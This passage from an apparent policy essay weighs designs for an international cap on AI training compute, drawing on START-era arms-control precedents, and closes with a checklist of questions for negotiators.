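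A cap that tightens in stages, as START I's did, could offset that progress. But governments might accept the early steps and postpone the later ones, as Washington and Moscow postponed START II's deadline. Warning signs would include requests for more time or chip orders that would exceed the next limit.

The schedule can also depend on events instead of dates. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let the head of a new agency change the training limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council of 15 countries approved it. The limits could then keep up with new training methods, but each government would be signing a limit that others could later lower.

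A cap tied to a forecast requires the same modest cut as the fixed cap in the first year, but it stops working if the forecast is too high. It also gives both sides a reason to exaggerate their plans during the talks. OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion data-centre project called Stargate in January 2025, but Dodge and Hochberg report that actual spending has lagged well behind. A ceiling based on such announcements could be higher than actual purchases from the start. If the ceiling kept rising while purchases fell, that would be a sign that the cap was failing. Updating the forecast every year would help, but a country could then raise its own ceiling by announcing more data centres.

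A cap set above current levels requires no cuts at first but limits any later rebound, as New START's warhead ceiling probably did for Russia. It looks like the easiest of the four to sign. But officials may treat the ceiling as a target and ask for money to reach it, or a government may leave as soon as the ceiling constrains it. Finke warns that developers who know when a limit will expire can spend its last years preparing for rapid growth. Warning signs would include budget requests that cite the ceiling as a goal and chip deliveries timed to arrive just after it expires.

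A cap with slack is also a poor choice for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. At the forecast rate, the country would take 1.7 years to grow from 100 units to 200, and the cap would restrict nothing until then. Scher and colleagues want the limit in place before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would also have to control its use.

How a cap ends matters for all four designs. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave on four months' notice. The fastest data centre took about four months to build, so the other countries would have some time to respond.

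### A checklist before signature

1. What does the cap count, and how does it compare different kinds of chip?
2. What range of computing would each country have without the agreement on the date the cap takes effect? Is the ceiling below that range, inside it or above it?
3. Who bears the cost of the cut, and what does each government gain from the other's?
4. Could each side detect a serious violation before the training run finished, and what else would its inspectors learn?
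5. What would the cap require if chip purchases fell by 80 percent, or doubled?
6. Who can change the limit when training methods improve, and how quickly?
7. How fast could each country expand after the cap expired or its rival gave notice?
8. What would an observer expect to see within two years if the cap were changing nothing?
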